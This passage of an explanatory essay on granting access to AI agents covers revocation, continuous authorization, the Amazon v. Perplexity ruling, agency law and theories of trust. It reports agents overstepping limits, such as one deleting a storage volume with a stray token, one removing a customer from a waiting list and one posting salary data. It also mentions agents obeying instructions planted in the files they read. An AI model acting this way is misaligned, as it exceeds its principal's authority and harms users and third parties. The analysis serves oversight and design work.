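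Mishra and Sharad would record only metadata: the type of action, the resource, its sensitivity and whether anything left the organisation. An investigator could then see that an agent opened a table of salaries and later shared something outside, without the log storing any salaries. The investigator couldn't tell whether the shared file contained them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the metadata for a long time and the contents briefly, in a separate store that only investigators can open. The metadata also needs some protection, because the fact that someone opened a colleague's medical file can itself be sensitive.

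### What revocation can stop

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. For an agent, this has to cover the token in use, any refresh token that could be used to get a new one, and any tokens held by sub-agents. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the service learns of the revocation some other way.

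Saving the result of a permission check causes a similar delay. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent checks its authority at start-up and then relies on the saved result. An attacker who takes over one of its components can then use account functions that should have required a new check. The guidance recommends verifying identity and authority for every request, a rule Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

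Even immediate revocation can't undo work that has already happened. Zhou and Zhang argue that its effect depends on how far each operation has got:

| When access is revoked, the agent has ... | Effect of revocation | What else the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| not yet read the records | Stops the agent from reading them | Nothing more is necessary |
| copied the records into a draft | Leaves the copy untouched | Restrict or delete the copy |
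| submitted a request that is still pending | Doesn't cancel the request | Ask the service to cancel it |
| delivered a message | Can't recall the message | Ask the recipient to delete it |

As well as closing a retired agent's account, Australian agencies should securely decommission its data, stored memory, tools and logs, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. An agency would have to keep the logs for as long as investigators might need them.

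An agent can affect people who never dealt with it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that completed a user's task partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Revoking the agent's access afterwards would not have restored the customer's place on the list.

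Access is even harder to withdraw when agents are shared. Suppose a reviewing agent works for both the report assistant and a finance assistant. Ending the report assistant's delegation shouldn't stop the finance work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that removes one link in a chain of delegation and lets a shared agent keep its access while another valid route remains. Cutting off the reviewing agent entirely therefore requires finding and removing every route.

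### A purchase that may have gone through

Revocation is especially awkward when nobody knows whether an action has happened. Take again the agent that may buy one printer, with a shared ledger to enforce the limit:

1. The ledger reserves the printer under order number P-17 and notes which version of the grant allowed it.
2. The agent sends the order, but the connection fails before the shop replies.
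3. The user changes her mind and revokes the grant.

Revocation stops the agent from trying again, but the shop may already have accepted P-17. As Zhou and Zhang explain, the user has to ask the shop about the original order or find some other confirmation of its outcome. What she can do then depends on the shop:

| If the shop offers ... | The user can ... | But ... |
|---|---|---|
| status reports | find out whether P-17 went through | she may still have to return the printer |
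| cancellation | try to stop P-17 | the request may arrive too late |
| detection of duplicate orders | safely retry under the same number while the grant is valid | the shop may not reveal whether the first attempt worked |

Until there is an answer, the ledger should keep the printer reserved.

Disabling all of the agent's credentials at once may remove the only way to ask about P-17. The company could instead keep a permission that only allows checking and cancelling existing orders, or give that permission to a member of staff. If the order did go through, a refund would return the money, but the shop would still have the user's name and address.

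### Checking authority again as conditions change

Someone has to notice a problem before revoking access. Several proposals would have software reconsider an agent's authority whenever relevant conditions change.

A change in what the agent does is one possible trigger for a review. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales data and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Software could flag the agent's first use of a new kind of data and the first time it shared anything, because neither followed a new approval. The flagged actions would need review, since the cause might be an attack, a mistake or a sensible change of plan.

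*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. A test result counts only while it is valid and applies to current conditions. For example, a trading agent might have passed its tests in a calm market. If prices become volatile, the results remain valid but no longer apply, so the system can lower the agent's trading limit or require a person's approval. The agent can regain authority when conditions improve, up to a limit set by its principal.

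When a company replaces the model inside an agent, approval based on tests of the old model also shouldn't carry over automatically, because overreach can vary greatly between versions of a model.

Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, to catch actions that are already waiting:

1. The system approves a trade under epoch 41, and the trade joins a queue.
2. Market conditions change, the agent's limit falls and the system moves to epoch 42.
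3. The trade reaches the front of the queue. The gateway compares the numbers and refuses it.
4. If the agent still wants to trade, it has to get approval under epoch 42.

Nobody changed the policy in this example, so a system that rechecks approvals only when its policy changes would have allowed the trade.

The evidence for the approach is thin so far. Shajari tested it with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, which shows that the software follows its own rules in one setting. A company would have to specify which tests depend on which conditions, and if it missed a dependency, old authority would stay in force. The final check has to happen at the point where the action takes effect, because conditions could change between an earlier check and the trade. Once a real broker has accepted the order, a new epoch can't stop it, so the firm has to ask the broker to cancel it.

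## Whose permission does an agent need, and who answers for it?

A principal can give an agent access only to what she controls. An agent that shops for her uses her password and her money, but it also uses a website whose owner may not want it there. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser includes an agent. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the resulting decision as the first federal appeals ruling on the problem.

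### Amazon's objection to Comet

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Comet runs on the user's computer, like any other browser, and offers an optional agent called the Assistant. When a shopper asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

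Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a label called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use this label to reveal that an agent was active, so Amazon could not easily block it. Amazon found another way to recognise Comet and blocked it. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity then released an update to get round the block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label.

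In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that the disguise made it harder to manage security risks. It added that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The part of the CFAA at issue applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the Assistant out during the case.

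### Two permissions

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction, after indicating at the hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's authorization. In *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats whether the customer's consent was enough, or whether the website's terms controlled, as a central question in the case.

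Chesney relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held Power liable in 2016. On this view, a user's permission doesn't override the platform's ban, just as a tenant who lends a friend her key doesn't overrule a landlord who has banned that friend from the building.

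Chesney also thought the injunction would do Perplexity limited harm because Comet could still work on other websites, Courthouse News reported. She refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond that Perplexity had requested. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* says Perplexity based that amount on its own market valuation. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

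### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

On 4 August, a panel of three judges vacated the injunction in case No. 26-1444. Smith's reasoning for the panel has four steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a body such as a company. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
2. A company could still gain access by using a tool. The question is therefore whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court had defined access in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of one.
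3. Only the shopper's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots from the shopper's computer and sent instructions back to it. Those activities by themselves did not amount to entry.
4. The shopper was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Smith added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its customers might count as accomplices, and he doubted that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. The claim under California law failed for the same reason, though that law also covers anyone who *causes* a computer to be accessed. This wording seems a better fit than the federal wording for a company whose servers determine the next click.

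The first step, that the Assistant is not a person, can't decide the case alone, because a burglar is still responsible for a break-in done with a crowbar. The case depends on whose tool the Assistant was, and the ruling's answer to that depends heavily on where the software ran. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, explains that in an agentic browser the browser engine communicates with the website, while the model nearly always runs on the provider's server. Comet's arrangement is therefore common, but other agents run both the browser and the model remotely.

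| Design | Which machine contacts the shop | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Browser on the shopper's computer, model on the provider's server | The shopper's | The shopper accesses the shop, on the facts the panel considered |
| Browser and model both on the provider's server | The provider's | Undecided |
| Agent with a token issued by the shop | Either | The shop has agreed to the access, within the token's scope |

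Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that counted as entry. He also left open tort claims, which cover civil wrongs such as negligence, and said the outcome did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

He also did not decide whether a customer's permission can substitute for Amazon's. Because the panel decided that the customer was the one entering, it did not need to go beyond "access" to consider "authorization". It therefore did not reject Chesney's distinction between the two permissions.

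### After the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September, which left the panel's decision in place.

Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta. Shoppers who used it saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, which is how a credential broker works.

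Muse may test the limits of the August ruling. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Muse runs on a secure virtual machine with its own browser. If that machine belongs to Meta, a computer under Meta's control contacts Amazon directly, and the third step of Smith's argument no longer applies. So far Amazon has relied on its contract instead. This is awkward because, as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out, Amazon's complaints are all about Meta, but the Conditions of Use bind the shopper.

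On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the Ninth Circuit. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). She has since narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The reason may be that the Assistant has a different technical design on those devices. The Ninth Circuit's decision concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon can still win at trial.

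### Who has the better case?

Amazon argues that because it owns the store, a customer can decide what happens to her account but not who may operate Amazon's machines. It says shopping agents should work with stores that have agreed to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. It also argues that hidden agents defeat ordinary security, because a company can't set limits for agents it can't distinguish from customers. And in Amazon's view, Perplexity does much more than a browser maker, since its servers determine what to click and the company has said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

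Perplexity can answer that the Assistant does only what the customer could do herself. Apple's browser fills in her address and card number at the checkout, and nobody thinks Apple has accessed Amazon's computers. If a website could bring a hacking claim over software it objected to, it could also use the law against rivals and critics. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, because it earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025 and agents don't look at advertisements.

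Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity has the better argument about hacking, since an anti-hacking law is a crude way to settle a dispute over software that customers chose to use. But Amazon is more persuasive on disclosure, because a customer's right to use an agent doesn't obviously include a right to have it pose as her.

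Much of the dispute comes from Comet's use of the shopper's login. Comet worked inside a session the shopper had already opened, so Amazon had no chance to agree or refuse. An OAuth token would have recorded both the shopper's permission and Amazon's.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Whether Amazon must admit an agent is a separate question from whether the agent's acts bind the shopper. Courts have long decided the second question for human representatives. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Estate agents and company buyers are examples. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, sets out the main rules.

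An agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to take it. Some of this authority is express. The rest is implied, and covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job and whatever he can reasonably infer from her instructions. For example, an agent told to post a parcel may buy the stamps.

Under apparent authority, a purchase binds a company if the shop reasonably believes that the buyer may act for the company, and that belief is traceable to something the company, as principal, said or did. This holds even if the company had privately forbidden the purchase. Giving the buyer a job title can be enough, but the buyer's own assurances are not.

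Suppose courts applied these rules to the report assistant. The employee has told it to send the reviewed report to Alice, but its token has the scope "send mail". The company has also used it to arrange deliveries with Bob, the supplier.

| What the assistant does | Actual authority | Could an outsider hold the company to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends Alice the reviewed report | Yes, express | No contract is at stake |
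| Looks up Alice's address | Yes, implied | No contract is at stake |
| Orders paper from Bob, who has filled such orders before | No | Probably, unless Bob had reason to doubt it |
| Agrees to buy Bob's business | No | Almost certainly not, since Bob could not reasonably believe it |

The token is the same in all four cases. Between the employee and the assistant, its scope is weak evidence of what she authorized, because she gave a specific instruction and "send mail" was the narrowest permission available. Similarly, a caretaker with a master key knows that he may not search the desks. The scope would be stronger evidence if she had said only "deal with my correspondence", because a broad permission might then help to show how much she meant to allow.

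The token is better evidence for an outsider, provided that he sees it or its effects. A service that receives a valid token after the employee has agreed to its scopes can point to her consent. Bob never sees the token, only an order from an address that the company has used before and allowed the assistant to use. A limit also protects the principal only if the outsider can discover it. A shop that receives a signed mandate to buy a printer for under £150 can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend £400, but the shop can't see a limit in the agent's private instructions.

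The official commentary on Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, covers a similar case. If a customer gives someone her card and authority to use it, and that person exceeds the authority, she bears the loss unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The commentary refers to a person, so it is unclear whether it applies to an AI agent. But the same reasoning would make it risky to give an agent a broad payment credential, whatever instructions came with it.

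The stray token at PocketOS doesn't fit these categories well. Crane never gave it to the agent, so the agent had no actual authority to use it. Railway could argue that its customer created the token and left it where software could find it. Such carelessness can sometimes prevent a person from denying that someone had authority to act for them, but the account's terms of service would probably matter more.

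### Loyalty, care and the outsider's remedy

A human agent has duties to his principal as well as the power to act for her. The duty of loyalty requires him to act for her benefit in everything connected with the job. He may not take a secret commission, deal with her on his own account without her consent, or use her confidential information for himself. The duty of care requires him to be as competent and diligent as people in his position normally are. He must also stay within his actual authority and tell her what she would want to know.

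An AI agent can act in ways that would breach each of these duties. If the assistant uses its mail token to place an order nobody asked for, it has gone beyond its instructions, even though the token allowed the message. If it orders the right paper at the wrong price, it has fallen short of the care a competent buyer would show. Loyalty is harder to apply to software, which can't receive a bribe itself, though its developer can. A shopping agent could favour sellers who pay its developer, and the shopper might never find out. The same concern applies to a shopping agent supplied by the store, so a duty of loyalty makes most sense as an obligation on the company that builds or runs the agent.

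The lack of an agent to sue also affects outsiders. When a human agent makes a contract without actual or apparent authority, the principal may adopt it afterwards (ratification). If she refuses, the outsider can usually recover from the agent, who implicitly promised that he had authority. An AI agent can't pay, so if Bob has prepared an order that the company rightly disowns, he has to bear the loss or find a claim against the company or the AI agent's maker. The company has a similar problem when a contract does bind it. It could have sued a human buyer who disobeyed instructions, but against a software supplier it has only the claims allowed by its contract with the supplier and the general law.

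Some harms don't involve a contract. If the assistant sends Bob records that contain customers' addresses, the customers' complaint doesn't depend on what authority the assistant had, because they never dealt with it. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it forbade. No settled rule extends this liability to AI agents, so the customers would more likely argue that the company was negligent in letting one assistant read the records, read untrusted text and send mail.

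### Legal agents or tools?

The *Restatement* doesn't count software as an agent. A commentary on its definition of a person describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats an unexpected malfunction like that of any other instrument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, also treats programs as tools, although it uses the term "electronic agent". Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

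A company can be held responsible for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

Some scholars would still apply agency law. Chopra and White (2011), in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argue that courts could treat a program as its user's agent for making contracts without first making it a legal person. The program's acts would then bind the user only if they fell within its actual or apparent authority. Suppose an agent told to buy a £150 printer orders one for £900. If the agent is merely a tool, the order is the shopper's own, and to get out of it she has to persuade a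 court to excuse a mistake. Under agency law, the court asks whether the shop had good reason to believe that the agent was allowed to spend that much. The two approaches will often give the same result for an ordinary purchase, but they are more likely to differ when the shop could have checked the agent's limits and didn't.

The concept of actual authority may not fit AI agents, because it depends on what an agent reasonably believes and it is doubtful that a program believes anything. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying objective standards of conduct to the people and companies that use AI, who should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. For the report assistant, a court could ask how a competent clerk would have understood "send the reviewed report to Alice", without having to inquire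 into the model's state of mind.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for identifying problems than for solving them. An AI agent, like a human one, may have information its principal lacks and discretion she can't fully control. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

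The law could also treat an AI system's maker as the legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplies hiring software, was an agent of the employers who used it. The applicant alleged that these employers had delegated the work of rejecting candidates to Workday. Unlike a model, a company can owe duties and pay damages. But the theory doesn't suit every product, because a firm that sells a general-purpose model knows far less about a particular task than a firm that screens applicants.

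People may also be able to claim against the maker under product liability law. The European Union's 2024 directive treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury, damaged property and some lost data without proving negligence, but it would not cover the price of an unwanted printer.

Agency law's tests of authority seem worth borrowing even if the law still treats software as a tool, because they distinguish what a principal told the agent from what an outsider could reasonably rely on. A token's scope doesn't make that distinction. The rules that depend on the agent being able to pay can't be applied to software in the same way, so somebody has to decide whether the user, the deploying company or the maker is liable in its place. Users can control the instruction and sometimes the scope, while makers control how often the model exceeds either one, so there is a reasonable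 case for dividing liability along those lines.

### A tool with its own name

Smith's description of the Assistant as a tool fits poorly with the advice from Microsoft and NIST to give each agent its own identity. NIST's principles even make the agent itself accountable.

The two positions are compatible if identity is only a means of tracing what happened. An agent's name in a log, like a lorry's number plate, helps an investigator find the person or company who should answer for it. "Accountable" in NIST's sense can't mean that the agent itself pays or suffers a penalty.

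But identification makes an agent easier to refuse. In September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Amazon used its file of instructions for automated visitors to tell 99 named agents to stay off the entire site. Muse had no published name, so Amazon could not list it, and its visits looked like an ordinary customer's. The August ruling did not require the Assistant to identify itself. A developer who follows the security advice may therefore lose access that a less open competitor keeps, at least until the competitor is caught.

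## Is giving an agent access an act of trust?

Agency law gives a human agent duties of loyalty and care because his principal has to trust him, and he can let her down. If an AI agent is only a tool, it isn't obvious that a principal can trust it at all. An employee who connects the report assistant to her mailbox and says she trusts it may mean only that she expects it to work, as people do when they say they trust a ladder.

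Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance, which means depending on something to behave as expected. People rely on lifts, for example, without thinking a lift owes them anything. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, so they also disagree about what a principal should look for before she grants an agent access.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) shaped most of the later discussion. Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could harm her, but doesn't expect him to. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." For example, if someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the only local shop, customers may keep buying there because they expect the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

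Trust differs from mere reliance in that it can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

Baier's explanation of why people take such risks applies closely to giving an agent access. Nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so people need helpers, and the position that lets a helper help also lets them do harm. A helper needs some discretion even on a simple errand. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts the child to bring it home if the mailbox turns out to be sealed.

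But discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with decorating. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it deleted a volume to fix a credential problem. Baier thinks that normal people pick up cues about where these limits are. The tests of over-privilege found that AI agents do so unevenly.

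Baier counts firms and nations among those people can trust, but a machine without good will doesn't qualify. Her later lecture *Trust* (Baier, 1991) describes a mother who would attack anyone who endangered her child, as dependably as "a well-programmed robot". Baier doesn't think such dependability is enough for trustworthiness, because a trustworthy person uses judgement and sometimes surprises us. An AI agent isn't much like that robot, since it chooses its own steps and certainly surprises people. But nobody has shown that it cares about the person whose mailbox it is using. That person takes on the risks of the agent's discretion without the good will that, for Baier, makes them reasonable.

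In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by InterPARES Trust, Russell Hardin argues that one person trusts another when she thinks he has an interest in taking her interests seriously because he values their continuing relationship. He calls this "encapsulated interest". For example, a garage owner who wants a customer to come back has a reason to repair her car properly, even if he doesn't much like her.

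An AI agent has no obvious stake in being used again, but its supplier does, so how the supplier makes its money matters on Hardin's account. A company that depends on subscriptions will lose customers if its agent mishandles their mail, but one paid by sellers may profit when its agent picks the more expensive printer.

Katherine Hawley thinks that trust depends on commitments, not motives. In her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example. Suppose you regularly bring too much food to work, and a colleague comes to depend on the leftovers. If you eat everything one day, she goes hungry, but you haven't betrayed her, because you never committed to feeding her.

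Hawley also offers a counterexample to Hardin, in which an honourable person campaigns to have her imprisoned. His interests conflict with hers and she can't rely on him for help, but she has no reason to distrust him, since he is honest and never promised to help. *How To Be Trustworthy*, Metapsychology's review of her book, says that an unreliable person is not automatically untrustworthy.

An AI agent can write "I will send this only to Alice", but it's doubtful that anything obliges it to do so. A principal can more usefully ask which people or companies have made commitments. Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms disclaimed responsibility for keeping passwords safe. If they did, a customer could still rely on Perplexity to protect her password, but on Hawley's account she had little basis for trusting it to.

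### Trusting a rope

Baier, Hardin and Hawley all assume that a trusted party has motives or can make commitments. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also trust objects, in the sense of relying on them without thinking about whether they are reliable. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she has stopped thinking about whether it will hold.

Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges. A runner may have no other way across, so the advice is to pay attention while relying on the bridge.

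People also speak of being betrayed by objects, and by their own memory or hands. Nguyen's explanation is that trust lets people treat outside things as parts of themselves, so the shock when the ground gives way resembles the shock of a failing limb. He doesn't think the ground deserves moral criticism, and he presents this kind of trust as a second form, alongside trust between people.

Nguyen argues that the climber trusts the rope itself, not only the people who made it, because she can't infer from their intentions whether this particular rope is still sound after years of use. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work inside, so trust in such a system can't consist only of trust in its builders.

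In Nguyen's sense, people can trust AI agents, and many already do. For example, a developer who lets an agent run any shell command without asking her no longer questions each command, whether or not she should.

### The case for reliance only

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The argument begins with three conditions that the main theories of trust share: the person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes that it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. AI can meet all three.

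Some theorists treat trust as nothing more than a well-founded prediction. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and borrows an example from Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and depend on it, but he can't betray them because they never trusted him.

Other theorists think trust also requires the trusted party to act from good will, or to be someone who can be held responsible. Ryan thinks AI meets neither condition, because it can't feel anything and can't be held responsible. Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy lets the people who build and use it avoid blame.

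The argument about feeling is the weaker of the two. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill, who observes that a patient may trust a doctor just for being professional, without expecting any good will. Ryan also limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and describes their emotional reactions as programmed in advance. That description poorly fits an agent that works out its own steps.

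Neither objection affects the argument about responsibility. The PocketOS agent could list the rules it had broken, but it couldn't compensate the car rental firms.

### Replies from those who extend trust to technology

*Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's wreck. Anyone who thinks we can trust only things that can betray us has to explain why so many people are mistaken. Ryan could answer that they are speaking loosely, like a teacher who says her laptop loves to crash during class. Ordinary speech is some evidence, but it can't settle the matter alone.

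Simion and Kelp base their theory of trustworthiness on obligations rather than speech habits. As *Beyond the algorithm* summarises it, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. Good will can strengthen trustworthiness but isn't required. An assistant built to send mail as instructed, with a long record of doing so, could therefore be trustworthy.

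This works well when the designer and the principal want the same thing. But a shopping agent that favours sellers who pay its designer may be doing what the designer intended. A principal therefore has to know whose purposes an agent serves before she takes comfort from its reliability.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff 2023) describes a proposal by Nickel that avoids some of these problems. For Nickel, trust means giving something discretion over a matter of value and expecting it to serve its proper purpose. The expectation can apply to an AI system, but blame for a failure goes to the designer, which answers Ryan's worry about responsibility, at least in principle. The proposal also fits a grant of access well. The employee lets the assistant decide how to find Alice's address, expects it to send the right report, and complains to a person or company if it doesn't. She may need to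 complain to the company that deployed the assistant, though, since a designer doesn't choose every permission.

Taddeo uses a separate term, "e-trust". Viehoff takes such labels to name a distinct phenomenon, which needn't conflict with theories of trust between people. Ryan cites Taddeo's work to support the claim that artificial agents have no emotions behind their actions. Someone can therefore accept that e-trust exists and still agree with Ryan that an AI agent has no good will.

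Viehoff regards the dispute as partly a choice about which concept of trust would be most useful. Either the narrow or the broad concept would do if everyone used the same one and understood its limits, but in practice people use the word differently. Viehoff also points out that limiting trust to persons means we cannot distrust anything else either, a drawback that defenders of the narrow concept overlook.

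That is a drawback, but a fairly small one. If a shopper's complaint is that her agent works very reliably for somebody else, calling it "unreliable" may not express that. She can still distrust the company that supplies it, provided she knows which company that is. For decisions about access, it seems safer to speak of relying on the agent and trusting the people who answer for it. A principal can then ask separately whether the agent is reliable and whether those people are trustworthy, and the answers can be very different.

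### How people treat AI systems

Many people don't observe this distinction. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people apply social rules to machines and attribute personalities to computers. In virtual reality, people have adjusted their moral judgements to match those of AI avatars, as they do in a group of humans.

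In one preprint covered by the review, participants said that "I trust the AI" sounded natural but "I trust the moon" did not. This doesn't show that they are right to speak of trusting AI, but it is evidence against the view that they are merely using the word loosely. If they used "trust" loosely about everything, they would presumably have accepted the sentence about the moon too.

Everett and colleagues distinguish how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy it seems. People judge character quickly from slight cues, and they do the same with AI. Making a system's workings easier to interpret has had mixed effects on how much people trust it. People judge whether a system seems sincere and ethical as well as whether it performs well. An agent that apologises gracefully could therefore be given access that its record doesn't justify.

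What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. Some say they trust a system but don't use it. In a cross-cultural study, also a preprint, people did the reverse. They reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. This research is only indirect evidence about access, because taking advice is a smaller step than handing over a mailbox. But it suggests that a company that wants to know how far its staff trust their agents should probably check the scopes they have granted before sending out a questionnaire.

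### Do permissions replace trust?

If an AI agent has no way to email someone, nobody has to trust it not to. Farrell (2004) reports in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that Hardin made a similar point about people. Someone holding a gun to another person's head can be so certain of that person's interests that trust is irrelevant. Baier likewise calls trust an alternative to vigilance and the threat of sanctions.

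If permissions settled every choice, the agent would have nothing to decide, and the principal might as well use an ordinary script. Baier considers a husband who concludes that his wife does what he regards as her duties only because she fears sanctions. He would be sensible to reduce her discretion almost to nothing, because she could use it to work against him without his noticing. As long as he leaves her some discretion, he has to trust her with it.

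Even if the assistant can write only to Alice, it can send her a misleading summary. The employee still relies on the assistant wherever the permissions leave it a choice, and on whoever wrote and enforces them.

Between people, restrictions can also express distrust. Pettit (2004) argues in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* that trusting someone in a rich sense means letting him see that you are relying on him, and expecting this to give him more reason to prove reliable. This can work because people want others to think well of them. A new treasurer may take extra care if given the keys to the cash box, because being given them is a sign of trust. Having to ask for the keys each time would remove that encouragement.

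Being trusted can change how a person behaves, and being distrusted can hurt his pride, so a principal has a reason to allow him more access than his record strictly supports. No comparable reason applies to an AI agent. Models are sensitive to wording, so an agent might behave differently if its instructions said that the user trusted it, but the user could say so without granting it any access. An agent also has no known pride that narrow permissions would hurt. The drawback of narrow permissions is failed tasks and interruptions.

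A narrow permission doesn't have to express distrust, even between people. On Hawley's account, you distrust someone only if you think she has a commitment and don't rely on her to meet it. So a hospital can keep its accountants out of the medicine cupboard without distrusting them.

### Limiting what is at stake

Permissions can also make it reasonable to rely on an agent that is far from perfect. Suppose that an agent does a job properly with probability *p*, which gains the principal *G*, and otherwise costs her *L*. Delegating is worthwhile on average when

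*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If delegating a purchase saves a user £10 worth of time but a failure could cost her £9,990, the agent has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time for delegation to be worthwhile. A spending limit that caps the loss at £90 lowers that threshold to 90%, even though the agent is no more reliable.

The calculation treats confidence in an agent as a single number. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) think this is a mistake. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, they describe trust as a structure of beliefs and goals that includes a theory of the other party's mind. Their point matters in practice even to someone who doubts that an AI agent has a mind. Suppose two agents have each sent 3% of messages to the wrong person, one because it confuses similar names and the other because it obeys instructions in the files it reads.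 A check on recipients might make the first safe, but the second could do much more damage if an attacker learned that it obeys those instructions.

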